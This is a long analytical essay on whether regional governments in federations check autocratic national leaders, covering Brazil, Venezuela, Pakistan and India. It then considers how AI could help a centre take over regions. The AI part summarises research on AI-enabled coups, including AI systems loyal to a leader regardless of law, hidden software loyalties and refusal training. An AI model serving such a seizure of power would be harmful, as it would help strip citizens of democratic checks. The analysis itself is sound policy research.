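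The comparison of breakdowns is weaker still, because it rests on four federations. The study dates India's fall into autocracy to 2019, but some scholars, such as the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney, did not consider India an autocracy. Reclassifying India alone as a democracy would cut the breakdown rate among federations from 50% to 25%.

The label "federation" also covers very different countries. Venezuela counts as one even though its presidents appointed the state governors until 1989. Many countries became federations because they were large or divided by language or religion, and such divisions can affect the health of a democracy regardless of its constitution.

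Kaufman and colleagues expected to find no overall effect, because they think regional governments protect democracy only in some circumstances. The statistics fit that theory, but they would look much the same if regional governments made no difference, so the evidence for the theory must come from the case studies.

### The two conditions applied to three countries

The two conditions are that regions have real powers and that enough of them stay outside the national leader's control. The researchers do not think any single power is decisive. They also warn that opposition regions may struggle to act together.

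| | Powers of the regions | Regions outside the leader's control | Outcome in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil under Bolsonaro | Police, courts, schools, hospitals and substantial taxes; elections run nationally | 14 of 27 after the 2018 elections, more later | Remained a democracy |
| India under Modi | Police and many services, but the centre can dismiss a state's government | 8 of 29 in March 2018 | Autocracy from 2019 |
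| Venezuela under Chávez | Some police and health services; almost no revenue of their own | 2 opposition governors elected in 2004 | Autocracy |

The researchers judged that Brazil largely met both conditions and that India and Venezuela met neither, so these cases can't show which condition matters more or whether one would be enough. The researchers also knew how each country had fared when they judged its regions strong or weak, and they set no threshold in advance.

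India is the hardest to classify. Kaufman and colleagues call its states weak because the centre has many ways to intervene, such as President's Rule. But Indian states command most of the country's police, and opposition states refused to carry out national measures. If their powers count as strong, the better explanation for India is that the BJP and its allies governed 21 of the 29 states.

### Brazil under Bolsonaro

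Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who praised Brazil's past dictatorship, became president in January 2019. Each of Brazil's 26 states elects a governor, as does the Federal District around the capital, Brasília. Brazil's state and local governments raise and spend more than those of any other Latin American country. Governors also command the military police, who despite their name are state forces that patrol the streets.

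Thirteen of the 27 Brazilian governors elected in 2018 were aligned with Bolsonaro, including those of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais, three of the wealthiest states. Eight belonged to the opposition and six to neither side. Bolsonaro's alliances soon broke down. João Doria of São Paulo became a possible rival for the presidency, and Wilson Witzel of Rio fell out with Bolsonaro over the COVID-19 pandemic. A court suspended Witzel on corruption charges in August 2020.

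Bolsonaro played down the pandemic and opposed restrictions, but most governors imposed them anyway. In April 2020 the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, confirmed that states and cities could do so. São Paulo's state research institute, the Butantan, also tested and produced a vaccine with a Chinese company. Bolsonaro said in October 2020 that the national government would not buy it, but in January 2021 his health ministry did, and Brazil's first vaccinations used it.

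The governors could do this because they already had the hospitals, staff and money, and no president could order a state to reopen its schools. But the dispute was about health policy, so although it shows that Brazilian states could defy a president, it is weaker evidence that they could stop one from staying in power illegally.

The police were a more serious worry. Governors legally command the military police, but this gives them little power if officers refuse to obey, and many officers supported Bolsonaro. In February 2020 officers in Ceará, a state whose governor belonged to the opposition Workers' Party, held an illegal strike for almost two weeks, and the army had to patrol the streets.

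In 2021 police officers were joining rallies for Bolsonaro despite legal bans, and he was trying to weaken the governors' authority over the police. In response, 25 of the 27 governors promised to keep the state police "within constitutional and legal limits". At least 11 of the 13 governors elected as his allies must have signed, unless some had left office by then. Few police officers took part in the protests after he lost the election of October 2022. The governors' promise may have helped, but it was easy to make, and officers also had their own careers to consider.

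The governors did not control the Federal Highway Police, a national force that stopped buses carrying voters on the day of the final round. The stops were most frequent in the north-east, where Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Bolsonaro's opponent, was strongest. The head of the national electoral court ordered the force to end the stops. Lula won by 1.8 percentage points, the court confirmed the result that evening, and most of Bolsonaro's allies among the governors and in Congress accepted it.

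Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that national institutions, including the courts and the armed forces, provided much of the check on Bolsonaro. Later evidence strengthens that view. In September 2025 the Supreme Federal Court convicted him of plotting a coup, after the former heads of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to support his plans.

According to the study, the courts stayed independent partly because power in Brazil is dispersed. A president who wanted to take over the courts would need a large, disciplined majority in Congress. After 2018 the legislature had 31 parties, most with strong roots in particular states and towns. This indirect protection is plausible, but Brazil's voting system also encourages small parties, and a unitary state could adopt the same system.

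On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, a crowd of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Federal Court and the presidential palace. Investigators questioned the loyalty of the Federal District's police and the conduct of its governor, Ibaneis Rocha, and a Supreme Federal Court judge suspended him. Lula took control of the district's security forces that day and kept it until the end of the month. If the constitution had not allowed this, officials who had just failed to protect the capital would have stayed in charge of its security.

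### Venezuela under Chávez

Hugo Chávez, an officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidential election in December 1998. Regional parties held 10 of the 23 governorships at the time, so the opposition had some power outside the capital.

An assembly dominated by Chávez's supporters wrote a new constitution in 1999. It lengthened the president's term, allowed him to run again immediately and abolished the Senate, where the states had equal representation, leaving a single-chamber parliament. His majority then enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. Chávez could do all this without the states because the courts, the prosecutors and the electoral council were national institutions. Only three states had taken over responsibility for schools by 1998.

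The national government also had most of the coercive power. The National Guard, with about 33,000 officers, was responsible for public order, and other national agencies handled criminal investigation, intelligence and traffic. Opposition governors and mayors could use their police to protect a march, but those police could not match the Guard. In November 2002 the government used soldiers to take control of the Caracas police from an opposition mayor. The following month the Supreme Court ordered the government to return control, but Chávez soon had the means to avoid such rulings.

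Local office later gave the opposition less power. Before the regional elections of 2008, the electoral council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates on corruption charges. Prosecutors pursued Manuel Rosales, Chávez's opponent in the 2006 presidential election, on similar charges after he became mayor of Maracaibo, and he fled abroad. The opposition also won the mayoralty of greater Caracas in 2008. The next year, the national parliament created a capital district under an official chosen by Chávez and gave it much of the mayor's budget and responsibilities.

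Weak regions were only one reason Chávez succeeded. Rising oil prices from 2003 paid for popular social programmes. Many voters associated the opposition with the discredited parties that had governed before him. The opposition won only two governorships in 2004 and then boycotted the 2005 parliamentary elections, which gave Chávez's supporters the whole chamber. Governors formed an association to defend their states, but rich oil states and poor rural ones wanted different things.

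### Pakistan removes a provincial government

Pakistan is a federation of four provinces, and in 2026 the opposition governed one of them, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, on the Afghan border. Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of former prime minister Imran Khan, had run it since 2013, except for a caretaker period in 2023 and early 2024. Khan has been in prison since 2023.

On 11 October 2026 President Asif Ali Zardari, acting on the advice of Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, proclaimed an emergency in 12 districts of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and put the whole province under its governor. The chief minister, Sohail Afridi, lost his powers, and an 11-member advisory council now helps the governor run the province. Zardari had also put Punjab under its governor for several weeks in 2009, after a court removed Sharif as that province's chief minister.

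The governor, Faisal Karim Kundi, represents the federal government, and the president appoints him on the prime minister's advice. In Geo News' *KP emergency, governor's rule* (2026), the lawyer Haris Azmat said that if the two governments now gave conflicting orders, the provincial police chief would have to obey the governor. The same applies to the officials who run provincial departments.

### How the federal government met the safeguards

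Article 234 of Pakistan's constitution allows a province to be put under its governor. It closely resembles India's Article 356 because both descend from the Government of India Act 1935, but its time limits are stricter. Siasat's *Pakistan Parliament imposes emergency in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) reports that governor's rule lapses after two months unless a joint sitting of both houses approves it, and can never last more than six months. The emergency in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa rests on Article 232, which has its own safeguards.

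| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| An emergency over internal disturbance needs a resolution of the provincial assembly | The federal government used an alternative route |
| If the president acts on his own, both houses must approve the emergency within ten days | Both approved it after three days |
| A joint sitting must approve the emergency and governor's rule within two months | It approved both after four days |
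| Governor's rule may last at most six months | It must end by April 2027 |

Pakistan added the provincial assembly's vote to Article 232 in 2010 to stop the centre from declaring emergencies over a province's objections. But the next clause covers a president who "acts on his own". The National Assembly's resolution relied on that clause, so the PTI majority in the provincial assembly had no say. If a president can always choose this route, a federal government with a majority in both houses has no reason to seek the province's consent, and the 2010 safeguard offers no protection.

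The federal government had those majorities. Arab News' *Pakistan parliament backs emergency rule in northwest* puts the joint sitting's vote on the emergency at 240 to 46, while Daily Pakistan's *Joint sitting of Parliament endorses emergency in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* gives 214 to 56. The Senate, where the four provinces have equal numbers of seats, also approved it. A party allied with the federal government led each of the other three provinces, so those provinces had little reason to defend the fourth.

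The six-month limit may not guarantee Afridi's return either. It applies to governor's rule under Article 234, but not to an emergency under Article 232, which also allows the centre to have a governor take over provincial functions.

### What each side claims

Federal ministers said Khyber Pakhtunkhwa had failed to fight militants. The law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, told parliament that the province had suffered more than 3,787 militant incidents in a year and that its government had put political activity first, according to Arab News' *Pakistan parliament approves emergency in northwest amid opposition uproar* (2026). The interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, accused provincial leaders of refusing to support security operations.

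PTI replies that the emergency was an attempt to dismantle its government and stop a planned march on Islamabad to demand Khan's release. Its chairman, Gohar Ali Khan, said the centre had removed a whole provincial government "out of fear of one meeting" (Geo News, *Parliament endorses emergency measures in KP as TTAP calls off talks*, 2026).

The militant violence is real, but the province cannot be wholly to blame for it, because the army, a national force, leads most operations against militants. The ministers' accounts of the march are hard to reconcile. The information minister, Attaullah Tarar, said PTI could have gone ahead with the march and that the government had asked only for a joint strategy against terrorism, according to Geo News' *Centre says no 'elected govt' overthrown in KP through governor's rule* (2026). But Naqvi told parliament that the government had accepted nearly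 all the opposition's demands and that the remaining disagreement was about ending the march. If Naqvi was right, the talks failed over a protest, which supports PTI's explanation.

### The courts and the detained ministers

PTI said after the takeover that the authorities had detained Afridi and several of his ministers. Officials used the Maintenance of Public Order Ordinance, which lets them detain people without charge to prevent disorder. PTI and others challenged the emergency and the detentions in the Peshawar High Court, the province's highest court. The court granted bail to 23 detained party activists and asked the governor to explain himself, according to UA.News' *Peshawar court removes petitions against governor's rule*.

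The Federal Constitutional Court then suspended the High Court's limits on preventive detention. Parliament had created the new court by constitutional amendment in November 2025, and the president appointed its first chief justice, Aminuddin Khan, on the prime minister's advice. Khan headed the two-judge bench that ordered the suspension on 5 November 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Peshawar High Court blocked from hearing 3-MPO Cases until further orders*. The appeal came from the government of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, by then run by the governor, so the province's own lawyers were defending a detention power that officials had used against its elected ministers.

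The constitutional court also stopped the High Court from hearing constitutional petitions filed on or after 12 October. Ali (2026) reported in *PHC strikes off petitions against governor's rule* that the High Court removed every challenge to the emergency from its list, including petitions for the recovery of Afridi and the speaker of the provincial assembly. Dunya News' *FCC allows PHC to hear Article 199 cases except governor's rule* (2026) reported that the constitutional court relaxed its order on 16 November but kept the ban on cases about governor's rule and preventive detention, and adjourned without setting a date.

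Opponents can still go to the constitutional court, where one petition against both proclamations has been pending since 20 October. But no court ruled on whether the takeover was lawful in the five weeks after it. India's Supreme Court was also slow to rule on dismissals, but it did not stop a High Court from hearing a challenge in the meantime, so Uttarakhand's chief minister won his first ruling within 25 days.

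Meanwhile the centre has been changing the province's laws. Presidential ordinances published in November removed provincial legislators' protection against preventive detention and the rule that the speaker must agree to their arrest, according to Daily Pakistan's *What Powers, Privileges have been taken away from KP Assembly Members* (2026). Other ordinances set up committees to supervise development projects. The prime minister chooses the members for the 12 emergency districts, and the governor does so for the rest of the province. If Afridi's government returned, other people could be running some of its work.

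Pakistan became a case after Kaufman and colleagues had finished their study, so it offers a small test of their theory, and the result fits. Khyber Pakhtunkhwa had its own police and administration, but it was the only opposition province, and its allies lacked the votes to protect it. The test is imperfect because Pakistan's army has long had great influence over the country's politics, and Pakistan was not a secure democracy to begin with.

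### Does resistance bring punishment?

Gardner argues that nobody can predict from theory alone whether regional democracy will survive when the centre turns authoritarian. He expects conflict between regional and central governments to escalate where they disagree about basic political commitments. In his reading of the evidence, regional governments often resist, and authoritarian centres usually respond by punishing and suppressing them. He thinks the most likely outcome, in federal and unitary states alike, is competitive authoritarianism, in which opposition parties can still contest elections but the government tilts the rules and institutions heavily in its favour.

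Pakistan and Venezuela support the view that national executives can remove or weaken regional governments that oppose them. Sharif's government removed the government of a province that was about to send marchers to the capital, and Chávez's government stripped powers from a mayor who had beaten his candidate. Brazil is the best counter-example. Bolsonaro attacked the governors for years but could not dismiss them. A Brazilian president needs the approval of Congress to keep control of a state, and the constitution cannot be amended while such a takeover lasts. A president who wants to amend the constitution therefore has a strong reason not to take over a state.

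The evidence probably exaggerates how often national governments punish regions. Dismissing a provincial government makes news around the world, but a region that quietly declines to carry out a national order and goes unpunished rarely does. Gardner says that firmer conclusions need more research.

Resistance may also have been useful even though it was punished. PTI returned to office in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa after the February 2024 election, when Khan was already in prison, and governed for more than two and a half years. During that time Khan's opponents did not control the provincial police, and his party could organise marches from the province that would have been harder to organise elsewhere.

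### When federalism helps autocrats

Regional governments can also threaten democracy. Political scientists have found many regions in democracies where a local ruler or party controls the courts, the press and public jobs so tightly that opponents cannot win. As Riker's objection implies, a federal constitution protects these rulers, too, from the national government. Kaufman and colleagues quote the political scientist Jenna Bednar, who argues that federalism may start democratic backsliding by letting authoritarianism "take hold in a state", but may also preserve democracy elsewhere in the country.

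A local autocrat can help a national one by delivering votes in national elections and seats in an upper house where small regions have as much weight as large ones. His police can also harass the national leader's opponents, as the police of Chávez's local allies did. A leader with such allies has no need to abolish regional government and can keep it as a reward for loyalty.

Regional office can also launch a national career. Opposition politicians in Venezuela used governorships to challenge Chávez, while Modi ran Gujarat for more than twelve years before he became prime minister. That gave him a record to campaign on and a group of officials and politicians who had already worked for him when he took office in Delhi.

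Money from the centre can make local autocrats more secure. The political scientist Carlos Gervasoni found that Argentine provinces relying mostly on national transfers tended to be less democratic, because their governors could pay supporters without taxing voters who might demand something in return. In Santiago del Estero, a poor northern province, Carlos Juárez and his wife dominated politics for half a century. The national government removed her as governor in 2004 and sent an administrator to run the province, using the same kind of power that Pakistan's government used in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa.

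## Would regional governments slow an executive that uses AI?

National executives that took over a region usually kept its staff at work. Berlin's police had new commanders within hours in July 1932, and Karnataka's civil servants worked for the governor after the Union dismissed Bommai in 1989. An executive with capable AI might need fewer of these people to obey. No study seems to have measured how much this would weaken regional governments, so any estimate has to rely on police numbers, court dates and surveys of how officials use AI.

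### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society. They argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running. Some may refuse, and a leader who expects this may not try. If AI systems did this work instead, a small group could take power without winning over anyone else.

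Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could deploy AI systems that obey him personally regardless of the law, that developers could hide loyalties in software others adopt, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. The first risk matters most for regional governments, because a prime minister can openly tell ministries which software to use.

The report is mainly about seizures of power over whole countries using AI that outperforms human experts at the relevant tasks. Applying it to the takeover of a region is a fairly direct inference. Madison expected the states to hold out against the federal government because it would have too few people, and much of a region's power to obstruct still comes from clerks and constables who can refuse to cooperate. Other obstacles, such as the 35 votes a chancellor needs in the Bundesrat, would remain however many AI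 systems the executive had.

One proposed safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the lost resistance. It would work less well against the takeover of a regional government, because most of those takeovers began with a formally valid order. A system trained to follow the law would probably have carried out the decree against Prussia until the State Court ruled on it, as Berlin's police did.

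### Why institutions may adopt AI slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known reason to doubt that AI will soon replace officials. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a later guide to it, they argue that AI changes society only when people deploy it. Developers first turn a capability into a usable product. Individuals then learn to use it, organisations adapt their procedures and staffing, and sometimes the law has to change. Better models do little to speed up these organisational and legal changes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

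Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to a tool and using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis could be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

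Other figures suggest faster change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI had reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations used AI. An organisation can count as a user if one team tries one tool, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work AI does.

The best recent evidence on governments' use of AI comes from *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. In the EU countries, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in 2023, and 36% said their organisation had adopted AI.

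| Workers in public safety and security | Had used some form of AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 59% | 37% |
| EU countries surveyed | 69% | 19% |

These two groups were small, with roughly 100 people in Britain and 57 in the EU countries. All respondents came from a paid online platform, whose members may be keener on technology than their colleagues. The survey also left out India, and because it is now 21 months old, it probably understates current use.

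The workers mostly used generative AI to write emails and to read, edit or draft documents. In every profession, they used it least for dealing directly with the public. About 80% of users said it made them more productive, but only about 30% said their employers now expected more of them. Officials who use AI for these tasks can still refuse to do them, so this kind of adoption does not yet remove their ability to obstruct. It does suggest that staff would need little persuading to use such tools.

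National governments can also adopt AI unevenly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that American agencies had adopted AI faster over three years, but a handful of large agencies accounted for most of the adoption, while staff shortages, caution and purchasing rules held back the rest. A national executive might need AI in only a few well-funded security agencies to take over a regional government.

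India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, is evidence for both sides. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) points out that fingerprint and iris recognition were not new when India introduced it. It spread because a national authority set standards and took responsibility for errors, and because banks and government offices rebuilt their procedures around it, which took years. But Aadhaar now has more than 1.4 billion holders and the Union runs it, so a new AI tool that relies on it would not need the same groundwork.

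Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to an executive willing to break rules. Purchasing law, data protection and legal liability slow adoption, but a government that is overriding a region may override those too. It may also accept wrongful arrests that would make an ordinary police force abandon the software. It would still have to learn how an unfamiliar administration works. Slow adoption therefore protects regions better against the replacement of a whole civil service than against surveillance, which a small team can run.

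### Gathering information

Before a takeover, a national government needs to know which police commanders might refuse orders, who controls the payroll, and who could bring a crowd onto the streets. In 1933 the Prussian police arrested Communists using lists that officers had drawn up before Hitler took office. A small team with access to phone records, police files, photographs and social media could now use AI to compile such lists. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance and warns that AI can also make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

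AI is worse at predicting what people will do. A police file may show that an officer attended a rally, but not whether he would disobey an order next month. AI can also make basic factual mistakes, as when Microsoft's Copilot gave West Midlands Police a reference to a football match that had never happened. An executive that relied on an inaccurate list of opponents would detain harmless people, which it might not mind, but it would also leave real opponents in command, which could ruin the takeover.

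A region can protect records that it has not yet shared. German Länder are in the best position because their police databases are separate. Indian states have already copied most of their crime records to Delhi, though they still hold registers of land and births.

This protection may last only as long as the regional government. After a proclamation under Article 356, the governor can order state officials to open registers they refused to share a week earlier. A region that wanted its records to stay closed would have to give control over access, in advance, to a body the centre could not replace on the same day, such as a court or an independent data protection authority.

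### Issuing the legal order

Current AI takes only minutes to draft a proclamation, a governor's report and the letters dismissing ministers. That saves little time, because executives could already act overnight, as India's cabinet did when it dissolved Bihar's assembly.

AI would make more difference to the number of orders that follow. Papen's commissioners removed 105 senior officials, but a commissioner with AI could issue thousands of individual orders, each with its own reasons and legal references, and the region's lawyers would have to answer them one by one. The lawyers could use AI too, but a judge would still have to read both sides.

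The same tools could weaken the *Bommai* test, which a proclamation can pass if some of the material behind it is relevant. Software could search years of police reports and news for every incident that made a state look ungovernable, and compile a file that would contain at least some relevant material. The state's best defence would be to show that parts of the file were false, which could be evidence of bad faith.

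An executive that uses AI still needs legal authority to override a regional government. In India, President's Rule needs Parliament's approval, and in Germany, federal coercion needs the Bundesrat's. These requirements work because the law specifies who must agree, and AI does not change that. They protect regions least in the United Kingdom, where the government needs only an ordinary act of Parliament.

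A region keeps its right to sue until a court decides otherwise. But the centre may claim to speak for the region in court, as it did in Prussia and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. A regional parliament or assembly speaker with an independent right to sue would be harder to silence this way.

### Commanding the police

Regional governments command far more police than their national governments do, except in the United Kingdom, where most officers belong to local forces.

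| | Police under regional governments | Police under the centre |
|---|---|---|
| India | 2,091,488 in states and union territories (January 2020) | 952,764 in six central armed police forces (January 2024) |
| Germany | Over 200,000 (estimate) | Over 50,000 in the Federal Police |
| Scotland | 16,430 (March 2026) | 8,357 in the NCA and British Transport Police in England and Wales (March 2026) |

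The Indian totals come from India Education Diary's *Bureau of Police Research & Development (BPR&D) releases Data on Police Organizations* (2020), a summary of official data, and PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. The first total includes Delhi's police, now about 86,000 people, who answer to the Union. The German estimate assumes the Länder employ four-fifths of all police and the Federal Police the rest. The Scottish and UK figures come from the Scottish Government's *Police officer quarterly strength statistics* and the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026). Neither column includes the 145,886 officers in the 43 English and Welsh forces, because they work for local chief constables.

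Police work combines physical tasks, such as patrolling and making arrests, with desk work, such as writing reports and checking records. The Home Office classes 90.5% of officers in England and Wales as frontline, but that includes officers who spend much of the day at a desk, so the figure does not show how much police work AI could do. If desk work takes up 40% of officers' time and AI does three-quarters of it, AI would do 30% of police work and none of the physical part. Both shares are illustrative assumptions.

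If some officers refuse to serve after a takeover, those who stay can move from their desks to the streets. The number of replacements the centre has to send is then

*replacements = officers × (share who refuse − share of work AI does)*

and it is zero if AI does at least as much of the work as the refusers did. The table applies this to three regions. Tamil Nadu's force is an estimate from its 160 police per 100,000 people and a population of about 77 million. The figure for North Rhine-Westphalia assumes that it has a fifth of all Länder police, in line with its share of the population.

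| | Officers | Half refuse, no AI | Half refuse, AI does 30% | All refuse, no AI | All refuse, AI does 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | 123,000 | 62,000 | 25,000 | 123,000 | 86,000 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 40,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 28,000 |
| Scotland | 16,430 | 8,215 | 3,286 | 16,430 | 11,501 |

On these assumptions, AI reduces the number of replacements the centre needs by 30% if all officers refuse and by 60% if half do, and it eliminates the need for replacements if only a quarter refuse. Partial refusal is more likely than total refusal because officers have salaries and pensions to lose, so AI would weaken the police as a check on the centre most in the more likely case.

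The result depends heavily on how much work AI does. If half of Scotland's officers refused and AI fully replaced 3.5% of working hours, the top of Narayanan's range, the gap would still be about 7,640 officers, close to the 8,215 without AI.

Germany's federal government could fill a gap of 8,000 officers in North Rhine-Westphalia, though it would have to take them from borders, railways and airports. Filling a gap of 28,000 would take more than half of the Federal Police. In Scotland, even with AI, the gap after a complete refusal would be larger than the NCA and the British Transport Police in England and Wales combined, and most NCA officers investigate crimes rather than patrol streets. The UK government would need about 8% of the officers in the 43 local forces, whose chief constables would have reason to object.

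In India, by contrast, a single state's police are too few to check the Union by refusing, even without AI. The Central Reserve Police Force, the Union's main internal security force, has about 300,000 people and could replace all of Tamil Nadu's police with two-fifths of them. Many states acting together could still be a check. If every state's police refused, the Union would need about 1.46 million people to replace them, even with AI doing 30% of the work. Its six armed police forces have fewer than a million people, many of whom guard borders.

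These forces are already stretched. According to PRS Legislative Research, states keep asking for them, and a parliamentary committee found that constant deployment left them little time for rest and training. By October 2022 the states owed the Union nearly 500 billion rupees for their services. Sending tens of thousands of central officers to one defiant state would mean taking some from states that had asked for them.

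The calculation leaves out local knowledge and the army. Central officers sent to Chennai would not know the city, and many would not speak Tamil, although current AI translates well. Soldiers could fill some gaps, but they have less training in ordinary policing, and Germany's Basic Law restricts their use.

The assumption that AI does no physical work matters most. Cameras and drones let a few officers watch a large area, but people still have to enter buildings and hold suspects. Facial recognition could not have moved the residents who surrounded the immigration van in Kenmure Street, Glasgow, but it could have identified them for prosecution later, and some might have stayed at home if they had expected that. If robots became able to make arrests, the centre could buy machines to do the physical work, and a region's advantage in numbers would count for much less.

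A region also has police stations, vehicles, radios and officers used to obeying its own commanders. Severing had all of these in 1932 and did not use them. The Prussian police never refused an order to serve, so Papen needed no replacements and AI would not have helped him that day. It might have mattered earlier, because a cabinet planning a takeover has to guess how many officers will refuse, and the plan would look safer if AI made them easier to replace.

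### Running the administration

AI could now do much of the regional clerks' work that is already digital. It can sort applications, check forms for missing documents, translate letters and draft replies. A central government that took over a region's benefits office could use AI to keep payments moving while it looked for new managers.

AI cannot teach a class, inspect a restaurant kitchen or nurse a patient, and the law often requires a particular person to make a decision. Northern Ireland's waste incinerator, for example, needed a minister's approval. An executive could change such laws only through its parliament.

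The size of regional administrations is also an obstacle. The German Länder and municipalities employ more than four million people, while the federation has roughly a third of a million civilian staff. Even if AI did half of the regional and municipal work, the federation would need about two million more people to do the rest, which is six times its present civilian workforce. The federal government could not run the country without the Länder's staff, though it might be able to run one small Land.

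The centre could take over only the few offices that the others depend on, such as payroll, tax collection and the register of residents. In India, the centre can already reach people without state clerks. Fortune reports that UPI, a payment system built on India's digital identity infrastructure, handles about 20 billion transactions a month. A Union government could use such systems to pay benefits in a state it had taken over, and voters who were paid on time would have less reason to complain about the takeover.

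Workers with rare skills can hold out longer than clerks, as power workers did in Northern Ireland's 1974 strike. AI might help soldiers run a power station from its manual, but they would still need access to its control systems, and the strikers would know the passwords and faults best.

Regional governments can also use AI to defend themselves. One that had lost staff or money could use it to keep services running, and its lawyers could use it to check thousands of central orders for errors. Much depends on who supplies the system. Police forces in England and Wales may come to rely on shared national IT, and several German Länder rely on one American company for data analysis. A region would be safer with models it could run on its own computers and a contract that a national minister could not cancel. Davidson and colleagues also want several institutions to have access to the most capable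 AI so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage, and regional governments would be obvious candidates.

But a region's own use of AI could also make the region easier to take over. If a Land replaced half of its benefits clerks with software to save money, a federal commissioner would have half as many people to persuade. The software would follow instructions from whoever held the administrator's account, whether or not the commissioner was legitimate. Esnaashari and colleagues found that workers were leading adoption, often ahead of their employers, and tools that workers adopt themselves leave those workers in place. The danger grows when a region goes further and cuts the jobs, because it would lose some of its power to obstruct the centre even if the centre had done nothing.

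### Outlasting courts and elections

A takeover succeeds if the centre makes hard-to-reverse changes before a court or an election stops it. In the earlier cases, courts took between three days and almost five years to rule.

| Central act | Days to a ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra: a BJP chief minister sworn in, 2019 | 3 | He resigned before the floor test |
| Uttarakhand: President's Rule, 2016 | 25 | The chief minister returned after the Supreme Court's floor test |
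| Caracas: seizure of the city police, 2002 | About 30 | The court ordered their return, but Chávez soon found other means of control |
| Prussia: Papen's takeover, 1932 | 97 | The ministers won back some rights, but no offices |
| Bihar: dissolution of the assembly, 2005 | 137 | A new election went ahead |
| Arunachal Pradesh: President's Rule, 2016 | 169 | The chief minister returned for three days |
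| Scotland: block on the gender recognition bill, 2023 | 325 | The court upheld the block |
| Jammu and Kashmir: end of autonomy, 2019 | 1,589 | The court upheld the change |
| Karnataka: dismissal of Bommai, 1989 | 1,785 | The court condemned the dismissal but did not restore him |

The table shows the time to the first substantive ruling or, for Maharashtra, to the order for a floor test. In Arunachal Pradesh, the judges ruled on the governor's earlier acts, not on President's Rule. The table omits Pakistan's takeover of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa because no court had ruled on it after 36 days.

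Five of the nine rulings took more than four months. The orders in Maharashtra and Uttarakhand came early enough for a floor test to decide who governed, but the rulings on Bihar and Karnataka did not return anyone to office.

AI could shorten the time the centre needs to make its changes permanent. The division of Jammu and Kashmir took effect 87 days after the government announced it. Much of the work was dividing staff, property and laws between two territories, which means searching records and drafting documents. Suppose a takeover now becomes hard to reverse after 60 days and AI cuts this to 20. The Uttarakhand High Court's ruling would then come five days too late, and the order in Maharashtra would be the only ruling in the table to come in time.

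Other steps would take as long as before, because elections need a campaign and polling stations, and laws need votes in parliament. Courts could also speed up if judges used AI to search evidence and the region's lawyers used it to prepare the case. But drafting time does not explain why judges let Bihar's election go ahead, or why nobody challenged President's Rule in Jammu and Kashmir sooner.

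An early order preserving the status quo would therefore help a region more than a faster final judgment. The State Court refused Prussia such an order in 1932. A court facing a takeover that relied on AI could forbid the centre to copy regional databases, delete records of what its software had done or close regional accounts until it had ruled. Undoing digital changes might also be easier than undoing earlier takeovers, though a court could never be sure of recovering copied data. A court can order the return of passwords in an afternoon, whereas Braun would have needed months to find and reinstate his officials.

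The centre's instructions to its AI systems might also leave better evidence than Papen's conversations did. If the systems kept records of those instructions and the government handed them over, judges could see when a minister asked for a list of officials to dismiss and what reasons he gave. Indian judges could treat these records as part of the material that *Bommai* already requires the Union to disclose.

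AI cannot remove the need to hold elections where the constitution still requires them, or extend India's time limits on President's Rule. The dismissed party can campaign throughout, using its own AI if it has the money, and can often benefit from its grievance over the dismissal. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that predicted attempts to manipulate elections with AI had not materialised. AI has become more capable since, so this is weak reassurance about the next Indian or German vote.

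AI could also affect elections by making central rule less unpleasant. People in a region run from the capital may turn against the national government when permits stop arriving and nobody answers the telephone. If software kept these services working, fewer voters would notice the loss of their regional government. Even without AI, Northern Ireland spent more than 25 years under direct rule, supported by an ordinary civil service. But if the software refused pensions by mistake, voters would know to blame the central government.
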